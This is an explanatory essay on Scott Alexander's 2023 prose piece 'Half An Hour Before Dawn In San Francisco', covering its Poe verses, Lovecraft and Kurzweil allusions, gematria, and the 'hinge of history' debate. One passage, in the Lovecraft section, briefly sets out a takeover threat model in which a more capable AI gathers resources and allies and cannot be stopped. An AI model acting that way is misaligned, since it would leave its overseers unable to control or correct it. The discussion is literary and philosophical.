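# Scott Alexander's "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco"

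## What is the essay, and what was happening when it appeared?

"Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" is a prose piece of about a thousand words by the American blogger Scott Alexander, who published it in March 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Verses by Edgar Allan Poe appear between the paragraphs. The narrator, early for an appointment, walks through San Francisco before sunrise and half believes that the people around him are about to end the world by building artificial intelligence. He takes most of this back when the sun comes up.

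Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *An Interview with Scott Alexander*, he practices at Lorien Psychiatry. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and deleted its posts in June 2020, when he learned that the *New York Times* planned to print his full name. He started its successor in January 2021 and revealed his full name there himself. Most of his posts are long arguments about medicine, science or politics, but he also writes fiction, including a novel, *Unsong*, and a series of satires about Bay Area house parties.

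The rationalist community's two main gathering places are his blogs and LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Rationalists, many of whom live in or near San Francisco, try to reason more accurately, relying heavily on probability theory. Many of them think that an AI more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. Alexander never explains this worry in the essay, probably because he could assume that regular readers already knew it.

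### March 2023

The essay was published between 14 and 25 March 2023. It mentions subscriptions to GPT-4, which went on sale on 14 March, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) released its reading on 25 March. The date is hard to narrow further. Earlier that year, recordings usually followed posts quickly, and the listing at Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* shows that recordings of posts headed 30 January and 13 February came out two days later. But the 25 March batch also included a post headed 13 March, so the recordings had fallen behind by then.

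GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Its maker, OpenAI, is described as "San Francisco-based" in Silicon Canals' *OpenAI announces GPT-4* (2023). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which Alexander prices at $20 a month, could use the model immediately, up to a cap.

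OpenAI had struck a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Microsoft was already building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Google had stepped up its own work in response.

The best-known protest of that spring came later in the month, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The dates make it hard to read the essay as part of the same argument. The letter is dated 22 March, but Bengio added his name only on the 29th,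 according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), when the recording of the essay was already four days old. Alexander does not mention the letter, and he very likely wrote before it became news.

By March 2023, the pandemic had emptied many of San Francisco's offices. California Sun's *First Republic Bank in free fall*, a newsletter from that spring, described California Street, in the financial district, as quieter than it used to be. On 27 March the mayor, London Breed, announced legislation to help owners turn downtown office buildings into housing. The AI companies were the exception. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both develop large language models, were based in the city, and a person could believe that the most important work in the world was happening there despite the half-empty offices. The return of engineers that Arena Magazine's *San Francisco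 Strikes Back* celebrates came later.

### The walk

The narrator says that he tries to avoid San Francisco, and that when he must go he surrounds himself with people, because otherwise he has "morbid thoughts". This time he has misjudged how long the journey to an appointment would take, and he finds himself alone on the streets half an hour before dawn. The sun rose at 6:57 on 30 March, according to KALW's *Almanac* (2023), and it rises slightly later in the middle of the month, so the walk begins at about half past six or a quarter to seven. He never says what the appointment is for, and the piece ends before he gets there.

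The skyscrapers bother the narrator first. On 20 March, the San Francisco Chronicle (2023) had judged that nothing about the city had changed more profoundly this century than its skyline. He calls himself an heir to Art Deco and "the cult of progress", someone who ought to look at tall buildings and feel proud of his species, but to him they look no more human than a termite nest. He credits them to "techno-capital", meaning technology and money working together as if they were a single creature with its own purposes, and says that he, a hairless ape, played no part in building them.

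The narrator could have stayed in Michigan, which had forests, lakes and houses with little gardens. Instead he and his neighbours pay enormous rents in San Francisco for "front-row seats for the hinge of history", a period whose events decide the long-run future more than those of other periods do. He suggests it would be a pity to have lived when lungfish first crawled onto land and to have missed it for cheaper rent in another tidepool. It would be just as much of a pity, he thinks, to have been alive 65 million years ago and nowhere near Chicxulub, the place in Mexico where the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit. He doesn't remark that the lungfish were starting something, whereas anyone with the best view of the asteroid would have died soonest, and he goes on to call the rent the best investment they will ever make.

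The next paragraph extends the doom to everybody. Democrats expect the end to come through climate change, Republicans through social decay and "techbros" through AI. Each group helps bring about the end it expects, Democrats by taking plane flights, Republicans by watching porn and techbros by paying for GPT-4. The passage ends with a borrowed line about having to go on with wicked deeds. Nothing here marks AI as more serious than the other two threats.

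The streets are getting busier. A vehicle from Muni, the city's public transit system, passes a line of self-driving cars, which wear their lidars (laser sensors on their roofs) "like silly hats". A few human commuters are out, some pumping "Arabian hydrocarbons" (petrol) into their cars and others pumping "Ethiopian methylxanthines" (coffee) into themselves. These fuels lead the narrator to think of the city as one big machine made of smaller ones, and then to consider what the machine might be for. He suggests a particle accelerator, a summoning circle or a stargate, and lets the reader choose. Whichever it is, it calls up something that its operators may be unable to send back.

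The piece names one living person, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist known for predicting that machine intelligence would soon transform the world. The narrator imagines him walking into his office at Google, somewhere to the south. According to the narrator, Kurzweil conjectured twenty years earlier that all of history, back through evolution and geology, was a series of accelerating movements that would reach their climax in about 2029, six years after the essay's present. The narrator thinks San Francisco does not feel like a place willing to wait that long, and calls it "the doomed summoning-city at the end of time". He blames the coffee for this thought, but the darkness makes everything look as if it were underwater, which reminds him of Poe. The first verses follow, five lines in which Death sets up a throne in a strange city in the west.

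Three people go by. The first two are a Muslim woman in traditional dress and a black man in African clothing, and the narrator takes their clothes as a message that everything that ever happened, anywhere, has converged on this spot. The third mumbles as he walks, and the narrator takes him for someone who understands the situation. "We nod at him and let him pass," he writes. The narrator was alone a few paragraphs earlier, but he now says "we" because he imagines everyone on the street, whether from Pakistan, Nigeria or Michigan, as part of an audience that has come to watch the end. None of them has spoken to him, and he is guessing where they come from.

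Four more lines of Poe describe a light that rises from a "lurid sea". The narrator finds his own version in a creek channel that reflects a billboard. He gives its wording only as "Something something SF". Upside down in the water, "SF" looks to him like "86", which leads him into gematria, the Jewish practice of reading meaning into words through the numerical values of their letters. He connects 86 with Abraham's age when Ishmael was born, and draws out a hidden meaning about producing an heir by unnatural means and having it "go badly for everyone". The heir is presumably AI, though he doesn't say so. He is about to state the moral when he interrupts himself to say that he has overcomplicated things, because S and F simply spell *sof*, the Hebrew for "end".

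After a third set of verses, in which Death looks down from a tower, Alexander breaks off again because the sun has just risen. He says that the world now looks "75% less eerie" and that all of this is stupid. It was only science fiction, which he notes is another S-F and a coincidence. He tries to reassure himself that words aren't so real that a piece of glass would come to life and kill you if you wrote every word onto it. He calls San Francisco a normal city full of humans, with sourdough bread, clam chowder and nearly perfect Detroit pizza, and says he even likes it somewhat.

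He once thought of naming his daughter Saffron in its honour. Her full name would have been Saffron Siskind, so the narrator is clearly meant to be Alexander himself. The girl seems to have been hypothetical, since he is coping with newborn twins in the later *An Interview with Scott Alexander*. He imagines that people would have admired her for her "normal organic body" and for being destined to live past the age of six. Kurzweil's date was also six years away, so a child born that spring would turn six as it arrived.

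In a short final paragraph, Alexander writes that it is a bright, clear morning, "and I almost believe it." The essay then ends with twelve more lines of Poe, its longest quotation, in which the water stirs and reddens and the city sinks while Hell rises to salute it.

### Form, and how much of it is about AI

Alexander writes in the first person and the present tense, in ten paragraphs of prose with four passages of verse. He repeatedly builds up a grand tone and then undercuts it with a joke. A phrase about the end of time is followed by a diagnosis of too much caffeine, and the lurid sea turns out, "okay", to be a creek. For most of the piece the jokes come soon enough to keep the narrator from sounding like the man mumbling on the pavement, but none follows the last verses. Sunrise should bring the strongest return to normality, but it doesn't quite, because each reassurance he offers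 has something wrong with it. For example, he points out that the city's children have organic bodies, which nobody would need to say about an ordinary city.

"Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" differs from Alexander's usual posts on AI risk. His post headed 13 March, which came out as audio the same day, opened with how people argue over the size of the risk and explained why he was less of a "doomer" than some others. The essay gives no probability, doesn't try to persuade anyone who doubts the danger, and doesn't propose what labs or governments should do. Its only date for the end is one that the narrator attributes to Kurzweil.

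The essay also contains much less about the AI industry than its reputation as an "AI essay" might suggest. "AI" appears once, in the list of apocalypses, and GPT-4 once, as something people pay for. Alexander mentions the self-driving cars in their hats and Kurzweil on his way to work at Google, the only technology company he names. He doesn't mention OpenAI, whose product had set off the excitement that month, or any startup. The sentence about the glass probably comes closest to describing the technology, since a large language model is, loosely, a great mass of human writing pressed into silicon chips, but the narrator brings up the idea only to dismiss it as an urban legend.

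We know little even about the billboard in the creek, because the narrator took in only two letters of it before starting to count. In *Joy and Curiosity 26*, a visitor's notes on a week in San Francisco, Ball remembers billboards urging passers-by to hire an AI "SDR", software that does the work of a junior salesperson. The sign in the creek may have been an advertisement of that sort, or one for a bank or a museum.

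## What do its quotations, numbers and images refer to?

Alexander names only Poe, Ray Kurzweil and the Torah as sources. Most of the unnamed sources are fairly easy to identify because he keeps a distinctive word or two from each. Searches turn up no source for one line that he puts in quotation marks.

### Poe's city and its towers

The verses are from Poe's *The City in the Sea*, and Alexander quotes 25 of its 53 lines. In the poem, Death rules a silent city in the far west where everyone is dead. The sea around it is still, and the only light comes up from the water. At the end the water stirs and the city sinks into Hell.

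Alexander quotes the 1845 version of Poe's poem. Poe first published it in 1831 as *The Doomed City*. The narrator calls San Francisco "the doomed summoning-city" shortly before saying he remembers Poe, so Alexander may have had the older title in mind. He could also have chosen "doomed" simply because it suits his subject.

The first quotation, from Poe, stops just before the lines that fit San Francisco best. Poe goes on to describe shrines, palaces and towers that "resemble nothing that is ours". The narrator makes nearly the same complaint about the termite-nest skyscrapers, which inspire "awe, but no kinship". Poe put it more strongly in 1831, when he wrote that our own towers "never loom / To heaven with that ungodly gloom". But Poe's speaker compares a strange city unfavorably with the buildings at home. The narrator can't make that comparison, because his own species has just built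 the inhuman towers.

Alexander credits the skyscrapers to "techno-capital". He is probably referring to the ideas of Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote in the 1990s about capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that uses humans until it no longer needs them. In his essay "Meltdown" (1994), Land described a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth. Alexander doesn't mention him, and by 2023 plenty of people used the word without having read Land. But Alexander had discussed Land's ideas in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay on destructive competition, and a techno-capital that "instantiates itself" sounds a lot like Land.

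The longest cut comes just before the ending. Poe spends twelve lines on how still everything is. The sea has no ripples and looks like a "wilderness of glass", and not even the jewels on the dead tempt the water to move. The line "But lo, a stir is in the air!" then breaks that long calm. Alexander replaces the calm with his own sunrise, so Poe's "But" now contradicts the narrator's remark that it is a bright, clear morning. This is probably the cleverest thing Alexander does with the poem. But the cut also removes the glass, which would have suited an essay that goes on to worry about words inscribed on glass, and the useless jewels, which would have suited a city as expensive as San Francisco.

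The poem is an imperfect match. Poe's citizens are past saving, while the commuters in San Francisco are still alive. In the 1845 version, only one city sinks. The 1831 version had two more lines, in which Death, having finished there, gives "his undivided time" to "some more happy clime". Those lines are closer to the narrator's fear, since people who worry about AI expect the damage to spread beyond one city.

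The Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore, in its notes to Poe's poem, suggests Sodom and Gomorrah as the location of his city. Tradition places them under the Dead Sea. Ian Lancashire, who edited the poem for the University of Toronto, reports that the Poe scholar Thomas Ollive Mabbott also chose Gomorrah, but objects that it doesn't lie in any "dim West". That phrase does fit San Francisco. In Genesis, God destroys Sodom between the births of Ishmael and Isaac, during the story that the narrator tells about the number 86. The narrator doesn't mention Sodom's destruction, and the overlap may be an accident.

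### What the city calls up

Methylxanthines are a family of chemicals that includes caffeine, and coffee originally came from Ethiopia. "Thick black" fits both coffee and crude oil, though the petrol in cars is thin and almost clear. Alexander gives both fuels their chemical names, which makes the commuters and their cars look like the same kind of object, small machines inside a larger one. This leads to the image of the summoning circle, in which the larger machine, whatever it is, calls up things "of dubious put-downability".

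That phrase comes from the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. According to *Marvel-Shadowed Providence* (2014), he wrote *The Case of Charles Dexter Ward* in 1927, and it first appeared in 1941, abridged in the magazine *Weird Tales*. Ward is a young man from Providence, Rhode Island, who discovers that his ancestor Joseph Curwen used to raise the dead. He finds an eighteenth-century letter to Curwen from a fellow sorcerer in Salem, which warns: "doe not call up Any that you can not put downe". In the novel, putting something down means sending it back with a second spell. Most people now know the warning in modern spelling, as SFcrowsnest's *The Case of Charles Dexter Ward* gives it: "do not call up that which you cannot put down". Alexander never names Lovecraft, but he uses both halves of the warning, the calling up and the putting down, and it is hard to see where else they would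 come from.

The letter fits AI better than the slogan does because its writer gives reasons. He warns Curwen that something he raises may be able to call up help of its own, and that Curwen's strongest spells may then be useless. He advises Curwen to ask the lesser spirits, since a greater one might not want to answer and might command more than Curwen does. People who worry about AI similarly say that a system more capable than its makers could gather resources and allies, and that the usual ways of stopping it might fail. The letter's writer also raises the dead himself and doesn't intend to stop, but he wants his friend to be careful.

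The image of summoning a demon had been attached to AI for years by the time Alexander used it. In October 2014, Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported on a symposium at MIT where Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies such threats, gives more of his remarks in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Musk reminded the students of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and added, "Doesn't work out." He wanted some regulatory oversight of AI, and a little over a year later he helped to found OpenAI.

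Two days before GPT-4 came out, Klein (2023) argued in *This Changes Everything*, a *New York Times* column, that fantasy novels and occult texts were better sources of metaphors for AI than science fiction. He credited his colleague Ross Douthat with the idea that building AI is an act of summoning. Klein had been spending time with AI developers since moving to the Bay Area in 2018, and he wrote of them, "They believe they might summon demons. They are calling anyway." Alexander may well have read the column, which came out no more than two weeks before his essay, but he didn't need it, since his wording goes back to Lovecraft and the general idea was already widespread. When the sun rises, his narrator dismisses the whole vision as "just science fiction", whereas Klein had just rejected science fiction as a way of thinking about AI.

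Klein's reporting also helps explain the unidentified quotation. After saying that everyone in the city is complicit in the ending they expect, Alexander quotes somebody who says that "we have to continue in wicked deeds", because stopping would mean denying who they are. The bracketed dots suggest that he shortened a real text rather than inventing one, and the speaker seems to be confessing for a group. Macbeth similarly says that he has waded so far into blood that going back would be as tedious as going on. But Macbeth is thinking about effort, while the unknown speaker has let "everything else" fade away and fears being no one. When Klein asked developers why they would build something they thought so dangerous, many of them told him, after a few pushes, that they felt a responsibility to usher in a new form of intelligence. They don't sound as guilty as the speaker in the quotation,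 but they have similar difficulty imagining themselves doing anything else.

Alexander later reused the image in his satire *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, published on Astral Codex Ten. In it, the message San Francisco sends its residents is that they should "pierce the veil".

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay of that name and in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to make the next, so each stage arrives faster than the last. Cells took billions of years to produce complex animals. Humans took a few hundred thousand years to get from their first tools to cities, and then only a few decades to get from the first computers to the internet. He treats biology and technology as one continuous process that begins with physics and chemistry. The narrator's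 self-correction ("all human history - no, all evolutionary and geologic history") is a fair summary of this.

The dates are less accurate. Alexander puts the "crescendo" in 2029, but Kurzweil predicted the singularity, the point at which change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, for 2045. For 2029 he predicted only that a machine would have reached human-level intelligence. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. Alexander's date may be a slip, but it may also be deliberate, since he has written about these subjects for years and "six years to go" is much more alarming than twenty-two.

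Alexander also makes Kurzweil's theory more final than it is. If the first stage of history lasted a billion years and each later stage took half as long as the one before, the stages would last 1,000 million years, then 500, 250, 125 and so on. Infinitely many of them would fit into 2,000 million years, and history would have a last moment. But Kurzweil's main evidence is the growth of computing power. Something that doubles every year is enormous after fifty years but still finite, and no particular year is the end of the curve. Even if the doublings themselves come somewhat faster, as he thinks they do, he has to pick a threshold. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. "The end of time" is Alexander's phrase. Kurzweil regards the event as closer to a beginning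 and looks forward to it, since he expects people to merge with their machines and live far longer.

The narrator's own two examples from deep time are both slightly inaccurate. The fish whose descendants settled on land were relatives of the lungfish, not lungfish themselves. The asteroid struck Chicxulub, on the coast of Yucatán, about 66 million years ago; "65,000,000 BC" is an older round figure. It left a crater roughly 180 kilometres across and wiped out about three quarters of all species. Most of the victims lived far from the impact and died because dust and soot darkened the sky and food ran out all over the planet, so living elsewhere would have helped a dinosaur very little. The narrator's later phrase "Chicxulub or bust" adapts "California or bust", a slogan of Americans heading west.

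### Eighty-six

The number comes from a billboard reflected in still water, which turns the letters upside down but keeps their order, so the S stays on the left. An upside-down S with blurred gaps could pass for an 8. An upside-down F has its two bars at the middle and the bottom, which makes a rough 6. The narrator is looking only at the shapes of English letters, so this isn't gematria proper.

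Alexander then says that eighty-six occurs once in the Torah, as Abraham's age at Ishmael's birth (Genesis 16:16). That seems to be true of eighty-six as a number on its own, though it also appears as part of 186,400, the number of men in the camp of Judah in the Book of Numbers. He retells the story around the verse and changes it in several places.

In Genesis 15, Abraham, still called Abram, never "tried to name" Eliezer as his heir. He complains to God that he has no child and that Eliezer, his servant, will inherit. God replies that the heir will be a son of his own. In chapter 16 his wife Sarah gives him her slave Hagar. Hagar becomes pregnant, Sarah mistreats her, and she runs away into the desert, where an angel finds her by a spring. The angel tells her to go back, promises her countless descendants, and says that her son will be "a wild donkey of a man". Hagar, not Abraham, hears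 this prophecy, and she hears it before the birth. The angel doesn't say that Ishmael is the wrong child. God tells Abraham that in chapter 17, thirteen years after the birth, when he announces that his covenant will pass to Isaac, a son Sarah will bear. In the same speech he promises to bless Ishmael and make him into a great nation. The line about living "in hostility toward all his brothers" depends on the translation, since the King James Bible has Ishmael dwell "in the presence of all his brethren".

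With the blessing gone, the narrator can announce what 86 means: an heir produced "by unnatural means" turns out badly for everyone, "because you rejected Eliezer". This makes no sense as a reading of Genesis. God was the one who rejected Eliezer, and he did so to give Abraham something better. Ishmael was also the son conceived naturally, since Hagar was of childbearing age and Isaac's mother was ninety.

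The sentence makes sense if Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and the best-known person warning that AI will kill everyone. On this reading, humanity ignored him, built an artificial heir and will suffer for it. The essay doesn't give a surname, so the pun is an inference, but a safe one, because nothing else explains why rejecting Eliezer should cause the disaster. Yudkowsky became more widely known slightly too late to help readers understand the pun. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson discusses the "arresting" prediction of doom that Yudkowsky published in *Time* that March, but it appeared on the 29th, after the recording of Alexander's essay.

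Alexander's narrator reads 86 as "unnatural means", but the number's much more famous meaning in Jewish mysticism is "nature", as he would have found if he had done the sums. Elohim, the Hebrew name for God in the first verse of Genesis, is spelled aleph, lamed, he, yod, mem, and the values of these letters add up to 86 (1 + 30 + 5 + 10 + 40). The letters of *ha-teva*, "nature", also add up to 86 (5 + 9 + 2 + 70). Varady (2012), in *Great Nature and the Gematria of Elohim*, follows the historian Moshe Idel in tracing this equation to the thirteenth-century mystic Abraham Abulafia, who took it as a sign that God and nature were the same. Three centuries later, Moses Cordovero explained it by saying that nature exhibits the divine will.

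The narrator doesn't use two other meanings of 86 that might still have served him. KabbalaOnline's *The Shield for the Sun* connects the same name of God with strict judgment, which would suit a doomed city. The other meaning, a much simpler one, comes from American restaurant slang, where to eighty-six something is to get rid of it.

Alexander breaks off at "He who has ears to hear, let", a formula with which Jesus ends parables, and starts again with *sof*, "end". This time the Hebrew is correct. The word is spelled samekh, vav, pe. Hebrew usually leaves out most vowels, and an English speaker would hear the word's consonants as S and F. Its value is 60 + 6 + 80 = 146, so this reading has no numerical connection with 86. The same word is in *Ein Sof*, "without end", the kabbalists' term for the infinite God, so "SF" could also have led him to endlessness.

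Regular readers would have recognised this game from *Unsong*, the novel Alexander finished in 2017. Aaronson, in *Unsong of unsongs*, praised its mix of Talmudic learning, computer-science humour and puns. In Unsong's *Interlude ב*, a character whose rule is that "nothing is a coincidence" finds the letters M, S and S at every turning point in history: Moses, Mesopotamia, Massachusetts. China doesn't fit, so he divides the pattern between Confucius, who gave the laws, and Mencius, who has the letters. The novel also pairs San Francisco's Treasure Island with the treasury of the Temple in Jerusalem. At sunrise, this piece's narrator says it is "just a coincidence" that "SF" also stands for science fiction, which contradicts the novel's main principle.

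Alexander was still playfully finding hidden meanings in *My Antichrist Lecture* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He matches the seven-headed beast in the Book of Revelation to Anthropic, which had seven co-founders, and derives a blasphemous meaning from each of their names. If one name in a hundred is blasphemous, he calculates, the odds of getting seven by chance are one in a hundred trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result would be evidence only if he had decided what counted as blasphemous before he looked up the names. He also identifies the AI scientist Ilya Sutskever with the prophet Elijah, partly because Ilya is the Russian form of the name. To confirm this, he turns a photograph of Sutskever upside down and reads the name of God on his forehead.

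## Does the narrator believe the end is near, and would he be justified?

The narrator of the Astral Codex Ten essay stops believing that the end of the world is near when the sun rises, though nothing has changed except that he can see better. Daylight doesn't make AI any less dangerous, so it doesn't justify his change of mind, even if the darkness was no reason to believe in the first place.

### Dread and daylight

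Before dawn, the narrator treats the catastrophe as a show he has bought a ticket to. He calls the rent an investment, but if he is right, the world may end before it pays off. All he can get for his money is to have been there. He doesn't claim to be in San Francisco to build AI or to stop it.

He still blames the audience. "Everyone here is complicit in their chosen ending," he says, and for the techbros that means paying for GPT-4. This is weak as a claim about money, because about 42 million people would have to buy a $240 annual subscription to match Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. One customer makes no difference to what OpenAI builds, just as one passenger makes no difference to the climate. Many people who give up flying know this, but they don't want a part in the harm. The narrator seems to share their feeling without giving anything up. The subscriptions may be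 better evidence about belief, since somebody who pays every month for the thing he expects to kill him probably doesn't expect it in the same way he expects ordinary events like rain.

The daylight paragraph ought to calm the narrator, but he keeps weakening his claim. He first says that everyone knows words aren't real, then admits he may have phrased that awkwardly and says only that the inscribed glass surely wouldn't come to life and kill you. He would not need that reassurance unless he had been thinking about language models, which do, loosely, put a mass of human writing into silicon. He can then deny only the coming to life and the killing. The imaginary daughter, whom people praise for being sure to live past six, is no more comforting, because Kurzweil's date is six years away.

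Then he describes the bright, clear morning and says he "almost" believes it. "It" must mean the morning and the ordinary city that goes with it, because the sentence mentions nothing else. So he can't quite believe that things are normal.

There is a good case that the narrator's dread is only a mood, but the ending fits better with the idea that normality is the illusion. He warns us at the start that he gets morbid thoughts when he is alone in San Francisco, he blames caffeine, and a walk through empty streets in the dark would unsettle plenty of people who had never heard of AI. But while he introduces the first verses by saying that he remembers Poe, the last ones come without introduction after he has stopped talking, and they contradict him. Alexander could have stopped at the pizza, but he chose to end with verses in which the city sinks.

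Even so, an 1845 poem about a sinking city is not evidence about San Francisco's future. Alexander gives readers reason to distrust the narrator's relief, but not to think that the end is near.

Alexander's non-fiction suggests why he might have wanted both moods. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (13 March 2023), he listed other people's estimates of the risk from AI, which ran from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. He put his own at about 33%. No mood corresponds to a one-third chance of doom, so a person with that estimate can be frightened for half an hour and then go and eat pizza, without either mood matching what he thinks.

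He didn't live as though he were sure the end was near, either. In Astral Codex Ten's *In The Long Run, We're All Dad*, he recalls worrying that he might have an amazing child and that "the world would end in 2027" before the child got a chance. He and his wife tried for a baby anyway, and had twins.

### Parfit's hinge and MacAskill's doubts

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that we are living through it. He argued that science and technology had changed the world faster in the previous two centuries than ever before, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their descendants too. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Since Parfit's hinge lasts for centuries, someone could agree with all of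 this and still expect 2029 to be an ordinary year.

Parfit asserted the claim without arguing for it at length. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) tried to make it precise enough to test. He measured a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then. An era can therefore be very dangerous without being influential, if nobody can reduce the danger.

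This definition exposes a problem with the narrator's charge of complicity. MacAskill counts what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have kept him out of politics but didn't bother, counts as highly influential. The narrator needs a similar assumption, because it makes little sense to blame people for an ending they couldn't have prevented. Yet the speaker he quotes insists there is no choice but to continue in wicked deeds. If the people of San Francisco really have no choice, they will see the catastrophe up close, but they aren't living at a hinge in MacAskill's sense.

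MacAskill thought it very unlikely that we are among the most influential people ever. Suppose humanity survives and a trillion trillion people are still to come. If you start by treating yourself as a random member of that crowd, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the odds of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely to turn up if the claim were true as if it were false. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance, MacAskill put that ratio at about three, and he didn't think informal arguments about future technology deserved much more.

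MacAskill also called the claim "fishy". If you deal a whole pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. In the same way, if you conclude that you live at the most important moment ever, you should suspect your reasoning. His example is Li Si, an adviser to the state of Qin in ancient China, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is slightly awkward, since Qin did go on to unify China, though the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

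MacAskill's other argument was that later generations know more. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. MacAskill expected our successors to see us in much the same way.

MacAskill's calculation assumes that humanity survives. This matters a great deal for the narrator, because he compares his own time both to the lungfish coming ashore and to the asteroid at Chicxulub. If our time is like the lungfish's, trillions of people may follow us, and it would be a remarkable coincidence to be here at the start. If it is like the dinosaurs' last days, hardly anyone will follow us, and the people alive today are a sizeable share of everyone who will ever live, so MacAskill's numbers would no longer be tiny. His numbers count against the belief that we are choosing the fate of a galaxy, but they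 don't show that people will ever fill one.

MacAskill thought the strongest argument on the other side was economic. World output was growing by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be brief, and we are living through it. New technologies also arrive quickly in such a period, so a decisive one is more likely to appear then. MacAskill accepted that the most influential people might well live within the next few thousand years, but he saw no strong reason to pick this century. His colleague Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence and criticised both of his arguments against the claim.

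MacAskill later moved a long way towards the view that he had doubted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that people who reasoned in detail about how things worked had been beating those who relied on long-run averages. His examples were the pandemic, solar power and AI. He also argued that spending on AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, which makes the next five or ten years "a special time". He acknowledged that he had compared the two groups' records informally, and that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, didn't share many of his new views.

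Alexander has a stranger explanation of why we might seem to live at the hinge of history. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he suggests that advanced civilisations would especially want to simulate that period. Real people are spread across the whole of history, while simulated people would cluster around the singularity, so the closer you are to it, the likelier you are to be simulated. He gives a 66% chance that the singularity is "intimately related to the universe being a simulation". On this argument, the narrator's apparent closeness to the singularity is a reason to suspect that he is in a simulation. Alexander's main argument against the idea is that it is "too weird".

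### What counts as a typical lifetime?

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer proposed a much faster way to dismiss the narrator's fears. Cosmologists assume that humans don't occupy a privileged place in the universe, and deBoer wanted people who write about AI to assume that we don't occupy a privileged time either. He named Alexander as one of the writers who failed to do this, and Alexander replied that September in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. They were arguing about the belief on which "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" depends, though neither of them discussed that piece.

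DeBoer was arguing against the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposed they would last another 50,000, making 300,000 in all. He asked why, if Harari lives to 100, his ".33%" of human existence should contain the most important part. Alexander noticed that the figure should be 0.033%, which makes deBoer's point look stronger.

Alexander's real objection was that important events don't fall evenly across the calendar. Asteroid strikes do, so for them deBoer's method is right. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live when there are more people to write plays, and about 7% of all the humans ever born are alive now. Inventions and the dangers that come with them depend on technical progress, which has been heavily concentrated in recent times. Nobody should have thought a new doomsday weapon as likely in a century of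 the Stone Age as in the twentieth century. The chance of living through a great event therefore depends on what you spread the events over:

| Events spread evenly over | Share falling in one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.033%, for a 100-year life |
| Everyone born so far | 7%, counting people alive now |
| Growth in world GDP, in dollars | About 66%, since deBoer's birth |
| Growth in the logarithm of world GDP | About 20%, since deBoer's birth |
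| Growth in the logarithm of productivity | About 15%, since deBoer's birth |

The logarithm matters a lot because it counts every doubling equally. A farming revolution that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 adds fewer bushels than a new tractor that raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, but the revolution is obviously the bigger advance, so Alexander preferred the logarithmic figures.

Even on a logarithmic scale, the share of economic growth that falls within deBoer's lifetime depends on where history begins. World GDP tripled in his lifetime, from about $40 trillion to about $120 trillion. For that to be 20% of all logarithmic growth, the economy must have tripled five times altogether, starting from about $0.5 trillion. If it started a hundred times smaller, the share would drop to about 11%.

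From these figures, Alexander guessed a 15% prior probability that the greatest single advance so far would fall in deBoer's lifetime. He doubled this to about 30% for a singularity, which the economist Robin Hanson defines as a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, because there have been two such changes. As a check, he noted that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

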